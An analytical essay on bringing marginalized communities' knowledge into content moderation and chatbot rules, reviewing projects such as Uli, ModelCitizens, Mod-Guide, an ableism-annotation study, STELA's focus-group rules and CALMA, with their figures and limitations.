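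Some of the disagreement is surely noise. The team mistakenly sent a few posts to the same annotators more than once, and the annotator's answers varied for five of those posts. One Hindi annotator marked 412 posts as abusive only if undirected, which is puzzling because the directed question is the broader one. That annotator may have understood the questions differently from everyone else. English annotators also disagreed a lot about explicit language, where politics and identity probably matter less than they do for gendered abuse.

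But Dharini Priscilla, one of the Tamil annotators, pointed out that Tamil slurs can change from one city to the next. Annotators also differed in how broadly they applied the idea of gendered abuse. One English annotator marked 547 posts as abusive only if directed, which was more than half of all the posts that annotator considered abusive in either sense. Another marked just one such post out of 304 considered abusive in either sense. The comparison is rough because the two labelled different numbers of posts.

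The Tamil group was the most transnational but also agreed the most, so diversity alone doesn't explain the pattern. The team had too few Tamil posts to sample evenly across the range of scores, so the Tamil set may have contained more clear-cut cases.

My best reading of the figures would need

 more evidence to confirm it: the noise and the real differences are both substantial, and the dataset can't separate them. About 80% of the posts have only one annotator, so any disagreement about them is invisible. The annotators did not record reasons for their answers, and the released labels carry codes in place of names. Nobody can check whether the Dalit annotators, say, saw something in a post that the others missed. All the annotators were insiders, so the data also can't show how outsiders would have labelled the same posts, which later experiments on content moderation did test.

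Arora and colleagues released each annotator's answers separately so that others could study the disagreement. But to test classifiers, they used the majority answer, which discards a lone dissenter's answer even if she was the only one who recognized a casteist reference. Vetagiri and colleagues also used the majority answer and counted ties as abuse. They deleted emojis and symbols before training, which may have removed some clues to sarcasm.

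Arora and colleagues' better model, XLM-T, had macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the yes and no answers) of 0.70 to 0.77 in English, 0.73 to 0.81 in Hindi and 0.82 to 0.90 in Tamil. The contest winners scored only 0.616 on label 1, and just two teams submitted entries. These systems are old, and a newer model might score higher, but it would still be predicting the majority answer.

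### Why users accepted over-removal

The people interviewed for Uli thought it acceptable for the model to over-moderate some kinds of speech, such as hate speech, if this protected the person under attack. They also wanted it to catch posts that stay up because they break no platform rule.

This is reasonable for a filter that runs in one person's browser. The author of a hidden post can still speak, and everyone else can still read the post. If the filter makes a mistake, it affects the user, who chose the filter and can turn it off. She doesn't have to convince a moderator that she has suffered abuse, so the plugin avoids the kind of gatekeeping that Clanchy criticizes.

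The same labels would be much harder to defend as a platform's rules for deleting posts. CIS and Tattle's example of abuse under the first question is a tweet that complains of false cases under Section 498A, the Indian law against cruelty by husbands and their relatives, and calls for the law's repeal. A woman who has lived through such cruelty may never want to see that tweet. But it is also an opinion about a law, and deleting it would affect everyone who wants to argue about that law. Deleting too many posts could also hurt feminists, since some have reclaimed the word "slut", as in the SlutWalk protests.

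Cheshta Arora recalls asking a queer feminist whether trolls might use easy filtering to block posts by marginalized people. The feminist shrugged and suggested that nobody cared as long as the tool helped those under attack. She was probably right about a personal filter, because a troll who hides Dalit writers from his own feed doesn't stop anyone else from reading them. But if a platform deleted whatever enough users wanted to filter, trolls could get marginalized people's posts removed for everyone.

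Tattle's *Meta Hidden Words and Uli* reports that some creators type Indian-language slurs by hand into Meta's "hidden words" feature, which filters comments on their own accounts. A platform could offer Uli's slur list as an optional filter for each account without changing its general rules. This would still affect other people a little, because a creator's followers would not see the hidden comments either.

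### Uli in 2026

Very few people use the plugin. The Chrome Web Store's *uli* listing showed 54 users in early 2025, and the *uli* page on the extension tracker ExtScope showed 63 in June 2026. Tattle has put more of its effort into the slur list and teaching. Tattle's *What is Uli* (March 2026) announced a redesign and reported that workshops on abusive language had reached more than 500 people in six months.

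The slur list has grown to more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, according to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026), an ethnography of Tattle based on fieldwork in 2024. The list restores some of the detail that the tweet labels lost, because entries can record how severe a slur is, whether people use it casually, why it does harm, and whether it targets caste, religion or other characteristics. Contributors from feminist media organizations suggested a new category, "profession", because some sexual slurs also demean sex work. Users can now add slurs and notes themselves, according to Tattle's *Tech Developments on Uli-2025* (2025).

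Tattle has since used the approach to test chatbots. It had 23 contributors write Hindi prompts for a safety benchmark run by ML Commons, an AI engineering consortium. The contributors questioned the category "sex-related crimes" and argued for a focus on sexual violence. Tattle paid them 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the industry rate in India. It learned that funders would probably consider this too expensive for larger datasets.

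Control of the slur list is still unsettled. In 2022 Tattle was working out how to share any licensing revenue with contributors, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues still treat revenue, licensing and the right to withdraw a contribution as open questions. Most contributors they interviewed thought Tattle should make these decisions. Some had more urgent worries, and one journalist asked why online abuse was even a problem worth solving.

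Most also leaned towards letting platforms have the data, even for free. One called this unfair but added, "that is the reality that we've always lived in". Only one contributor pressed for more independence and control over how others use the data. It is probably too late for such control over the labelled tweets, because Arora and colleagues released them under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, reuse them as long as they give credit.

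## Three experiments with community knowledge in content moderation

Uli's annotators were all insiders. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) also collected labels from outsiders for *ModelCitizens*. They hired 828 people in the United States through the paid-survey site Prolific to rate posts about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people and about women. Three members of the group in question and three outsiders rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

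Annotators rated how toxic the post would be to that group, so the outsiders were judging harm to other people. Their labels differed from the group's on 27.5% of the 6,822 posts. Outsiders usually saw more harm than the group did, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but they more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. The social work students in Chicago had also missed much of the aggression that local experts saw. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by making a classifier stricter or more lenient across the board.

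The 27.5% figure probably overstates how much group membership matters, because members of the same group disagree too. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, depending on the group. If agreement within a group is similar, a rough calculation suggests that two panels of three people from that group would label about a fifth to a quarter of the posts differently. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference, since chance would produce about as many in each direction.

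Other datasets also show small effects of group membership. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, treat each judgement of offensiveness as the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift due to the annotator's demographic profile, and an individual remainder. In three datasets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. But the group's shift becomes visible when many members' answers are averaged, because the shift stays while the variance of the average remainder falls in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* people. One member, or even three, is therefore too few to be a good guide to a community's view. These annotators came from general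 pools, and the shift may be larger when people judge posts about their own group.

The posts in ModelCitizens also limit what insiders could contribute. The researchers took 2,520 of them from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities, and made the rest by using GPT-4o to generate Reddit threads around those statements. None of them resembles the Lil Durk lyric in the Chicago tweets. A score from 1 to 5 records how much a post hurts but not why, so the annotators had no way to pass on a concept that the researchers lacked.

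### What training on a group's labels changes

Suvarna and colleagues used the in-group labels as the correct answers and tested existing systems on 669 posts. They then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the remaining posts, each with a different set of labels.

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (Google) | 58.6% | 20.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 32.2 |
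| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 68.7% | 56.3 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 69.7% | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 64.3% | 64.7 |
| Llama trained on out-group labels | 72.3% | not given |
| Llama trained on both sets, by majority vote | 74.9% | not given |
| Llama trained on in-group labels | 75.2% | 71.8 |

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a system that never flagged anything would be about 60% accurate. Perspective was slightly less accurate than that. Perspective and OpenAI Moderation have very low F1 scores because they missed most of the posts that the targeted groups called toxic. Perspective did poorly partly because the researchers counted only scores above 0.7 as toxic.

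Suvarna and colleagues suggest that existing tools do badly because their makers relied too much on outsiders' labels. This explanation doesn't fit the study's results very well, because the outsiders in it mostly overestimated harm, while the tools underestimated it.

Training on in-group labels raised Llama's accuracy by 10.9 points, while training on out-group labels raised it by 8, so most of the gain came from having any human labels for posts of this kind. The remaining 2.9 points amount to about 19 test posts, and in-group labels beat pooled labels by only two posts. The test is small enough that each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. In-group labels may well be better for training than out-group labels, but the results show no real difference between in-group and pooled labels.

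In-group labels may be more useful for testing than for training. Without them, nobody could have measured how much harm the commercial tools missed. The choice of test can also determine which group's feedback appears better, as it did in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers to prompts about gender, and the researchers trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The paired models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points.

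The model trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher for emotional awareness than the one trained on Black participants' ratings. Another AI model did the scoring, so the gap may not reflect the quality of the feedback. Black participants had rated the same answers as considerably more emotionally aware than White participants had. The two groups may have meant different things by the term, and the AI judge's usage may have been closer to the White participants'. If so, Black participants' feedback lost points for departing from a standard they had no part in setting.

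Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. This is a reason to doubt the majority answers that researchers used to train classifiers on the Uli data. However, the full set contained about three times as many ratings, which may explain some of the difference.

### Mod-Guide: explanations from Hindu and Chakma contributors

For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 Hindus and 11 Chakma people in Bangladesh, where Hindus are the largest religious minority and the Chakma the largest Indigenous one. Over a month in late 2024, the contributors used a private Facebook or WhatsApp group to share things they found insensitive. The researchers asked especially for examples that acquaintances from the majority had dismissed or that platforms had left up after a report. The contributors also explained what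 was wrong with each example, drawing on scripture, human rights documents and their own lives.

These people already had the concepts they needed but lacked uptake. Most of the Hindu contributors came from disadvantaged castes, so upper-caste readings of Hinduism were less likely to dominate. The contributors produced 132 examples with explanations, 53 from the Hindu group and 79 from the Chakma group. The researchers put everything into Bengali, the national language. Three of the eight authors are Bengali Hindus, and none is Chakma.

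Mod-Guide uses retrieval. Before the language model answers, software searches a collection of documents for the passages most similar to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model was GPT-4, which is now long out of date. A user pastes in a post, and the system comments on it in the role of a teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector.

Two community experts who had not helped to build the collection compared comments that GPT-4 wrote with and without retrieval on ten posts. One held a qualification in Hindu scripture, and the other had represented Indigenous people at international meetings. One post told people who want the army out of the hills, "[You] don't even know that you don't know much". Most Chakma people live in the Chittagong Hill Tracts, which have a long history of militarization and displacement. Without retrieval, GPT-4's comment described the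 post as neither hurtful nor insensitive. With retrieval, the comment described it as dismissive, which the Indigenous expert judged more accurate. The Hindu expert found the comments without retrieval mostly correct but shallow, and preferred those with retrieval because they explained what idols mean to worshippers.

Mod-Guide's responses sometimes reflected little of the contributors' ideas. In one post, the writer mocks people who guard Hindu temples and offers to help if the idols need breaking. A contributor had explained, quoting the Hindu monk Vivekananda, why most worshippers need an image of some kind. Mod-Guide, in its mediator role, flagged the post as something that could offend people who value idol worship and suggested rephrasing it to promote mutual respect. It did not explain why idols matter, and it treated an offer to smash them as a problem of wording. Its suggested rewrite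 of the army post similarly invited everyone to discuss the matter and learn more, which might miss the point for someone whose family the army had displaced.

The tests were also easy. The posts came from the collection itself, so the search could find the post being tested along with a contributor's explanation of it. Das and colleagues didn't test new posts, which are what a moderator would face. They also didn't include harmless posts, so the tool's false-alarm rate is unknown. Even in these easy tests, the tool missed an obscenity aimed at Indigenous women, though it flagged another word in the same post, *upojati* ("sub-nation"), a demeaning term for ethnic minorities.

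In a separate test, 15 people from majority and minority communities judged which comments were most useful. The test compared the five roles only with one another, so we can't tell from it whether retrieval made the comments more useful. Preferences differed between Bengali and Indigenous participants, but not detectably between religions. The tool runs on the researchers' own website, and the platform moderators who ignored the contributors' reports can still ignore them.

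### Disabled readers preferred the AI's annotations

Contributors to Mod-Guide explained in their own words why a post was hurtful. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) tested whether an AI could write such explanations without human contributors, focusing on ableism (prejudice against disabled people).

The researchers had GPT-4o write seven very short stories, each about a character with a different kind of disability. In one, a blind woman named Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the people who later assessed the story found the phrase ableist, and some said it praised her too much for an ordinary task. For the human annotations, 110 disabled people marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections. All had degrees and some training in diversity or disability issues.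 The researchers combined their answers into one annotation per story. For the AI annotations, GPT-4o did the same three tasks.

More than a hundred other disabled people then assessed both versions. They agreed with the two equally often, about 72% of the time. The human version was slightly better at spotting ableism in six of the seven stories, and the AI version was better at correcting it in six of the seven. When asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI version, 23.4% chose the human version, and 32.7% had no preference.

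Readers liked the AI version for being short, consistent and easy to read. They valued the human version for its emotional depth and its knowledge of disability culture. The human version used terms such as "inspiration porn", the disability movement's name for presenting disabled people as inspiring simply because they are disabled, while the AI tended to write that a phrase "may reinforce stereotypes". In a story where colleagues gather to learn from an autistic engineer, the human version had her offer to teach them, which put her in charge of the scene. But readers also found the human version wordy and said that its corrections didn't always match its explanations.

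### Relief from explaining, or replacement

This result may mean that disabled people were glad to let a machine do the explaining. Smith and colleagues hope for something like this, because having to educate everyone else is a burden, and some critics consider it exploitation. A few comments support this reading. One participant wanted the tool to "spread to every workplace environment", and another thought it could persuade people who were new to the subject.

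But the people who chose the AI had only read annotations, not been asked to write them, so their choice didn't relieve them of any work. The reasons they gave were mostly about style. Relief would also depend on non-disabled people learning from the tool, and none took part in the comparison. There is better evidence of a different benefit. One autistic participant said that the feedback had "defined language that always bothered me, but I couldn't explain why". This is close to what happened in Lin Farley's discussion group, although Smith and colleagues don't say which version the participant meant.

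The other reading is that the readers preferred a fluent paraphrase to their own community's voice, but little of that voice remained in the human version they saw. The instructions had told annotators to sound as objective as a spell checker and to avoid "I" and personal anecdotes. GPT-4o then drafted a summary of the responses to each sentence, and the researchers edited it by hand to restore the annotators' wording. They settled disagreements by including everything, so one person's explanation could end up beside another person's correction, which may be why readers found the logic inconsistent. For the AI version, the researchers had tried several prompts until the annotations were coherent.

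The researchers also told participants that both versions came from an AI. This stopped people from favouring the human version out of loyalty, but it also removed a good reason to trust it, since someone who has lived with a disability has evidence that a language model doesn't. At the end, they revealed that one version came from disabled people and asked whether this changed anyone's mind. They don't report the answers, which would have been the most useful evidence for choosing between the two readings.

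Disabled people judged AI explanations more harshly in an earlier study. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments, mostly from social media. Disabled raters scored the comments' toxicity at 7.1 out of 10 on average, while three commercial classifiers averaged 3.3 to 4.0. Another 40 disabled people reviewed explanations by four language models and often found them generic, clinical or judgmental. One called them "condemnation with no explanation". Disabled people's own explanations used anecdotes, direct questions to the offender and capital letters for emphasis, and reviewers wanted the AI explanations to have more of this warmth and personal experience. Smith and colleagues told their annotators to leave such things out. But Phutane and colleagues didn't ask the reviewers to choose between human and AI explanations, so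 their results don't contradict the preference found in the later study.

The AI most likely won because its text was better edited. A fairer experiment would compare the AI's text with explanations in disabled people's own words, and with a version those same people had edited for clarity. If the edited version won, communities could use AI to tidy up their explanations and keep the final say. Smith and colleagues suggest paying disabled people to guide or do the merging next time.

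### AI models in place of community members

In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) describe a moderator built from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When its classification of a post is uncertain, it consults a "Community Agent", which is the same model supplied with Wikipedia material about the targeted group. Nobody from the group takes part, although Gajewska and colleagues write that the design "operationalises participatory involvement".

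The system caught 75% of hateful posts, compared with 42 to 59% for simpler ways of prompting the same model. Wikipedia helps with some posts. For example, an article on segregation explains the implication of a post calling for America to return to how things were "in the South before". But the labels came from the crowd workers who annotated the ToxiGen dataset. Suvarna and colleagues relabelled some of its posts because ToxiGen hadn't matched annotators to the groups under attack. The 75% therefore measures agreement with those workers, not whether a "Community Agent" for Muslims judges posts as Muslims do.

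Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared AI personas with members of the groups they portrayed, using 3,200 human participants. They also asked outsiders to imitate each group. Personas of non-binary people and of people with impaired vision often resembled the imitations more than the answers group members gave. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. The researchers attribute this pattern to the training data. Online text is rarely labelled with its author's identity, so a model learns about blind people largely from what others write about them.

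They found no such effect for toxicity labeling, because identity made little difference to either the humans' or the models' answers. This fits the small advantage of in-group labels in ModelCitizens. Using an AI substitute may lose little when the task is to pick a number, but much more when the task is to explain. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may imitate community members better, but that still wouldn't give the community any say.

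### What a community can correct later

If the Llama model trained on in-group labels makes a mistake, the community has to change the labels and retrain it. Retraining takes little computing power, since each of Suvarna and colleagues' training runs took about half an hour on two processors. Working out which of thousands of labels caused the mistake is harder. And because the researchers released the model, a correction won't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

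A prompt is much easier to change. Anyone with access to the AI annotator in the ableism study could rewrite its instructions in a minute or add definitions by disabled people. But those instructions ask for phrases that are "explicitly or subtly ableist" without defining the term, so its meaning comes from GPT-4o's training. The prompt contains nothing written by disabled people that they could revise or withdraw. Smith and colleagues first gave the model published anti-ableism guidance, but dropped it because the results were inconsistent and "overly critical". That was the researchers' judgement, and a disability group might have judged the results differently.

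Das and colleagues chose retrieval partly because it makes corrections easier. A reader can trace a comment back to the explanation behind it, and a new or revised entry takes effect without retraining. Deleting an entry also keeps it out of future answers, which matters to a community that regrets sharing something. Retrieval does not determine how the model uses the passages, however, as the mild comment on idol-breaking shows.

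This flexibility helps whoever controls the documents. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025), from the company Contextual AI, describes a moderation system that looks up a written hate speech policy. When the researchers added homeless people, Trump voters and furries (people who identify with animal characters) to the list of protected groups, the system recognized attacks on them with an F1 of 97. When they took one group off the list, it let through 97 to 99% of the posts about that group. Some edits had side effects. Removing homeless people from the list, for example, cut detection of attacks on Trump voters from 94% to 85%.

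The company's safety experts wrote that policy. An editor could add protection for a community and remove it the same day without asking any of its members. Mod-Guide's contributors are in a similar position. Das and colleagues want communities to keep adding to the collection, but describe no way for contributors to change or delete entries themselves.

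## STELA: rules drawn from focus groups with four underrepresented groups

*STELA* (SocioTEchnical Language agent Alignment; Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind drew 38 rules for chatbots from discussions with women and with Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people in the United States. The discussions took place between December 2022 and March 2023, in the first months after the release of ChatGPT. Unlike a label on a single post, a rule for a chatbot has to cover conversations that nobody has had yet, so the researchers had to decide how far to generalize from what participants said about particular examples.

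### The four stages

The researchers first prepared dialogues for the focus groups to discuss. Outside experts on online hate, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, listed themes and examples of abuse aimed at each group, such as calling Latino people "illegals" or implying that Southeast Asians have poor hygiene. The researchers used these themes to prompt Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to write both sides of conversations in which a user leads a chatbot into an inappropriate answer. From the hundreds of dialogues it produced per theme, they picked six to ten for each session and edited some of them. They looked for answers that were neither plainly harmless nor grossly offensive, to give participants cases they could argue about without exposing them to the worst material.

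In the second stage, a recruitment company found 44 fluent English speakers for the four groups: women (12), Latino (9), African American (11) and Southeast Asian (12). Each group had two 90-minute online sessions, with four to six people in each. Beforehand, participants spent about half an hour rating the dialogues for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and explaining their ratings. They then discussed the dialogues with a professional moderator and rated them again. Each participant received $150, or $75 an hour. Peter and Devlin, who criticize the study on other grounds, credit it with paying well and using small groups with room for debate.

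Participants never talked to a chatbot themselves, and the researchers mostly set the agenda. But in the first session with each group, the moderator asked what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to prepare dialogues for the second session. Participants in that first session could therefore change what the next participants would discuss, which gave them a small part of the inquirer's role that Medina describes.

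The third stage was writing the rules. Two of the researchers went through their notes and the transcripts separately. They sorted the remarks into approval of an answer, criticism of it, suggestions for a better one, and comments on the session itself. They wrote provisional rules only from the criticisms and suggestions. They kept a rule even if only one of them had found it, then merged similar rules from different groups.

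Finally, four experts on identity-based harms, one for each group, compared the rules with the participants' original words. A second review checked all the rules against the law, human rights principles and safety practice. Bergman and colleagues left feedback from the second review out of the published rules because that review, unlike the first, was not meant to defer to participants. They report that consulting experts revealed some conflicts between community rules and human rights or legal considerations, but they give no example. They also don't describe participants checking the rules. The researchers had sent participants a feedback survey after the sessions, so they could probably have contacted them again the same way.

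### From remark to rule

One participant complained that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean". The researchers turned this into a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The rule keeps most of the complaint's meaning because both are about manners.

Merging the groups' rules changed what they required. Under the Latino group's rule, the chatbot should not make assumptions about users and their preferences. The women's rule was against making "too many" assumptions, and the Southeast Asian group's rule mentioned only preferences. The merged rule forbids assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it, which is stricter than what the women's group had asked for. It is also close to a rule DeepMind had already given its 2022 chatbot Sparrow, which was to draw only those conclusions about a user that the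 dialogue supported. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the 2023 list of principles for the chatbot Claude, contains a version inspired by Sparrow's rule.

The groups may have had different assumptions in mind. In one dialogue the Southeast Asian group discussed, a user from a rural part of the region asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible. When told that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, it replies that the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant wanted the chatbot to say it couldn't judge this and refer the user to someone who could. Participants also worried that a wrong answer might put someone off higher education altogether. A general ban on assumptions covers this case, but an annotator wouldn't learn from it that a hasty "no" about funding can harm a poor applicant more than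 a rich one.

More disappeared from the African American group's discussion of technology jobs. In the dialogue, a user asks why African Americans are underrepresented in tech. The chatbot blames the digital divide, saying African Americans are less likely to have computers and internet access because of "socio-economic factors". One participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored how state administrations had helped cause the problem, since they "don't provide the same services to black schools."

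Bergman and colleagues quote this remark to show that participants wanted more context. Under the rules they cite alongside it, the chatbot should "note when a social and political issue is nuanced" and point users to useful resources. None of the rules quoted in the article mentions unequal public services or government actions. A chatbot could follow them by adding that the digital divide has complex causes, without telling the user what the participant thought was missing. Another rule requires multiple perspectives on social and political issues, so the chatbot might even present unequal treatment as one side's opinion, although the same rule requires it to say when one side has much stronger evidence. The conversion fails Fraser's test because someone applying these rules wouldn't draw the participant's conclusion.

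The researchers could reasonably leave out the specific claim about school services, since no ruleset can list every fact about American inequality and such a claim arguably belongs in what a model knows rather than in how it should behave. But they could have kept the point with a general rule, such as one requiring the chatbot, when explaining a gap between groups, to include any part that public institutions played in causing it.

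The women's group may have lost something similar. Their chatbot explained the wage gap by saying that women often take time out to have children. Participants objected that this left out women who can't have children or don't want them. Bergman and colleagues discuss the remark under the theme of consideration and respect, as a wish for the chatbot to include different identities. Participants could also have been objecting to the explanation itself, since time out for children can't explain the pay of women who never took any. They accepted that the answer might be accurate overall, which favours the researchers' reading, but asking them would have settled the question.

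Other rules kept the specific point a community had made. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants, and African American participants didn't want it to infer race from skin colour. A ban on a term is easy to turn into a rule because the rule can repeat the term. It is less clear how much of the rule on "illegal aliens" came from the participants, since an expert had already listed "illegals" as a theme, and the researchers had prompted Chinchilla for answers suggesting that Latino people might be undocumented. The rule that Bergman and colleagues present as unique to the Southeast Asian group forbids denigrating the customs of "a specific group of people", and nothing in it is particular to Southeast Asia.

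A Latino participant in effect proposed a test for bias. The participant said it would be "very strange" if a chatbot answered a question about the United States by calling it the most powerful country in the world, but with a reputation for gun violence and a regressive stance on human rights. Comparing that answer with answers about other countries reveals bias in ones that look balanced when read alone. The published rule says that the chatbot should not show prejudice against or preference for people because of their group, but an annotator could apply it conscientiously without thinking to make this comparison.

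### How the rules differ from the developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with the 57 rules for Claude, the 23 for Sparrow and the 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, placing some in more than one. For each set of rules, the table gives each category's share of the category assignments, with the number of assignments in brackets.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
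|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0% (0) | 4.2% (1) | 0% (0) | 21.3% (10) |
| Helpful | 4.9% (4) | 16.7% (4) | 6.7% (1) | 19.1% (9) |
| Humble | 4.9% (4) | 4.2% (1) | 0% (0) | 12.8% (6) |
| Considerate | 15.9% (13) | 4.2% (1) | 0% (0) | 12.8% (6) |
| Factual | 2.4% (2) | 8.3% (2) | 6.7% (1) | 10.6% (5) |
| Harmless | 30.5% (25) | 37.5% (9) | 73.3% (11) | 10.6% (5) |
| Honest | 15.9% (13) | 20.8% (5) | 0% (0) | 10.6% (5) |
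| Formal | 3.7% (3) | 4.2% (1) | 0% (0) | 2.1% (1) |
| Deferential | 11.0% (9) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Rights-respecting | 11.0% (9) | 0% (0) | 13.3% (2) | 0% (0) |

The zero for impartiality in the Claude column depends partly on how the categories are defined. STELA's example of an impartial rule is the one against prejudice towards people because of their group. Anthropic's list told the model to prefer the response that is "least discriminatory" by language, religion, opinion or origin, and at least two more of its principles mention discrimination or equal treatment. Anthropic took these from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Bergman and colleagues define "rights-respecting" to include freedom from discrimination, so they presumably counted these principles in that category. Moving three codings to impartiality would raise Claude's share to only about 4%, so most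 of the gap would remain. The 2023 list had nothing like STELA's rule about giving multiple perspectives on political questions.

The choice of dialogues explains some of the other differences. Participants discussed stereotypes and subtle slights in dialogues from which the researchers had removed the most toxic material. Participants had little reason to bring up weapons, self-harm or the long-term danger of AI, which take up much of the developers' lists, so the low share for harmlessness is poor evidence that these communities worry less about harm than Meta does. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the dialogues in advance left gaps in what the rules cover.

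The counts are also small, and two of STELA's creators did the coding, settling their disagreements by discussion. These limitations matter most for comparisons between communities. Bergman and colleagues say that the African American group produced more rules about helpfulness and humility than the other groups. In their table, that group has five codings for helpfulness, the same as the Latino group and fewer than the Southeast Asian group's eight. For humility, it has five codings, and the next-highest count is four.

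Bergman and colleagues suggest that epistemic injustice may explain why participants cared so much about impartiality. People whose experiences others routinely dismiss may be especially keen for a chatbot not to do the same. They call this conjecture, and the study can't test it because it had no comparison group. White men discussing dialogues about prejudice against white men might have asked for impartiality just as often.

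Developers' rules have since changed. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes guidelines that favour neutral answers based on consensus facts, or multiple perspectives where there is no consensus. This is close to STELA's rule, and Google's own AI lab had finished the focus groups nine months earlier. But the passage doesn't credit STELA, and a company that expects accusations of political bias has its own reasons to adopt such a policy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values the model should weigh.

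### Nobody seems to have trained a model on the rules

Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory, because participants didn't propose rules, use the chatbot directly or fully control the study's materials. It was also not fully deliberative, because nobody asked participants to reach a consensus. That may have been an advantage, since a group under pressure to agree could easily have dropped one person's remark about Black schools. Peter and Devlin object that the researchers then harmonized the participants' views themselves and aimed for rules that would suit every use. Their example is the rule that a chatbot "should not pretend to know the user personally", which would be a nuisance in a video game where the chatbot plays the user's old friend.

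Bergman and colleagues also leave open whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules do. They don't say which rule should take priority when being harmless makes an answer less helpful, and they expect annotators to have trouble with some of the wording. For instance, deciding when one side has "a much stronger factual basis" requires judgement, and people disagree about such judgements.

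No developer appears to have published a model trained on the 38 rules. Later researchers have mostly taken up STELA's method rather than its rules. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, cites STELA as an example of community-centred work. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 495 items from five sources to find out which principles work best, including Anthropic's principles and some written by the public, but not STELA's. A proper test of STELA's rules would resemble the one in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of them based on a public vote.

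STELA's most distinctive rules may be hard to train into a model. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that their trained models followed negatively worded principles well but struggled with positively worded ones. If this holds for other models, a ban on the term "illegal aliens" would probably work, while instructions to add context or give practical guidance would work less well. But Anthropic found in 2023 that much longer and more specific principles tended to be less effective than broad ones, so rules specific enough to preserve a community's particular point may also be less effective. Anthropic's method at the time also used only one principle for each judgement, so a rule about a single term would usually have been applied to conversations where it was irrelevant.

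These obstacles may matter less now. Anthropic's 2026 constitution is largely prose that explains the reasons behind its guidance, and a document like that could include an account of why "socio-economic factors" was an inadequate answer. Bergman and colleagues propose adding participants' reasoning to the guidelines that annotators use, which would preserve more of what people said than the rules do. But participants can't decide whether their reasoning is included, and the study gives them no way to revise or withdraw a rule.

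### CALMA: participants name the values themselves

In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) try to reduce the researchers' influence where it was strongest in STELA. Participants choose what to ask the chatbot, label its answers in their own words, and decide among themselves which labels to combine. The aim is to find the "axes" that matter for a particular use, which are qualities on which answers can vary, such as how much emotion they show. Where an answer should fall on an axis is a separate question.

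The researchers tried this with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all US citizens, and 15 professionals from India. They paid $17 an hour, much less than STELA did. Both groups used a chatbot set up to help high school students with history. The process again had four stages:

1. Participants learned about the chatbot's purpose and how to label text. The training examples came from an unrelated subject, to avoid suggesting answers.
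2. They talked to the chatbot about whatever they liked. The MIT students asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, for example, and the Indian participants about colonial rule and Kashmir.
3. They labelled the values they saw in its answers, then grouped the labels.
4. They met to agree on a list of axes, with definitions and examples.

The labels varied widely, even for the same text. The MIT students all read a short account of Thanksgiving, which described the Pilgrims sharing a harvest meal with the Wampanoag, and their labels included "factual", "dry", "incomplete", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students mostly meant racial bias and cultural framing. Merging everything labelled "bias" would have hidden this difference. Neither group's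 final list has an axis called "bias".

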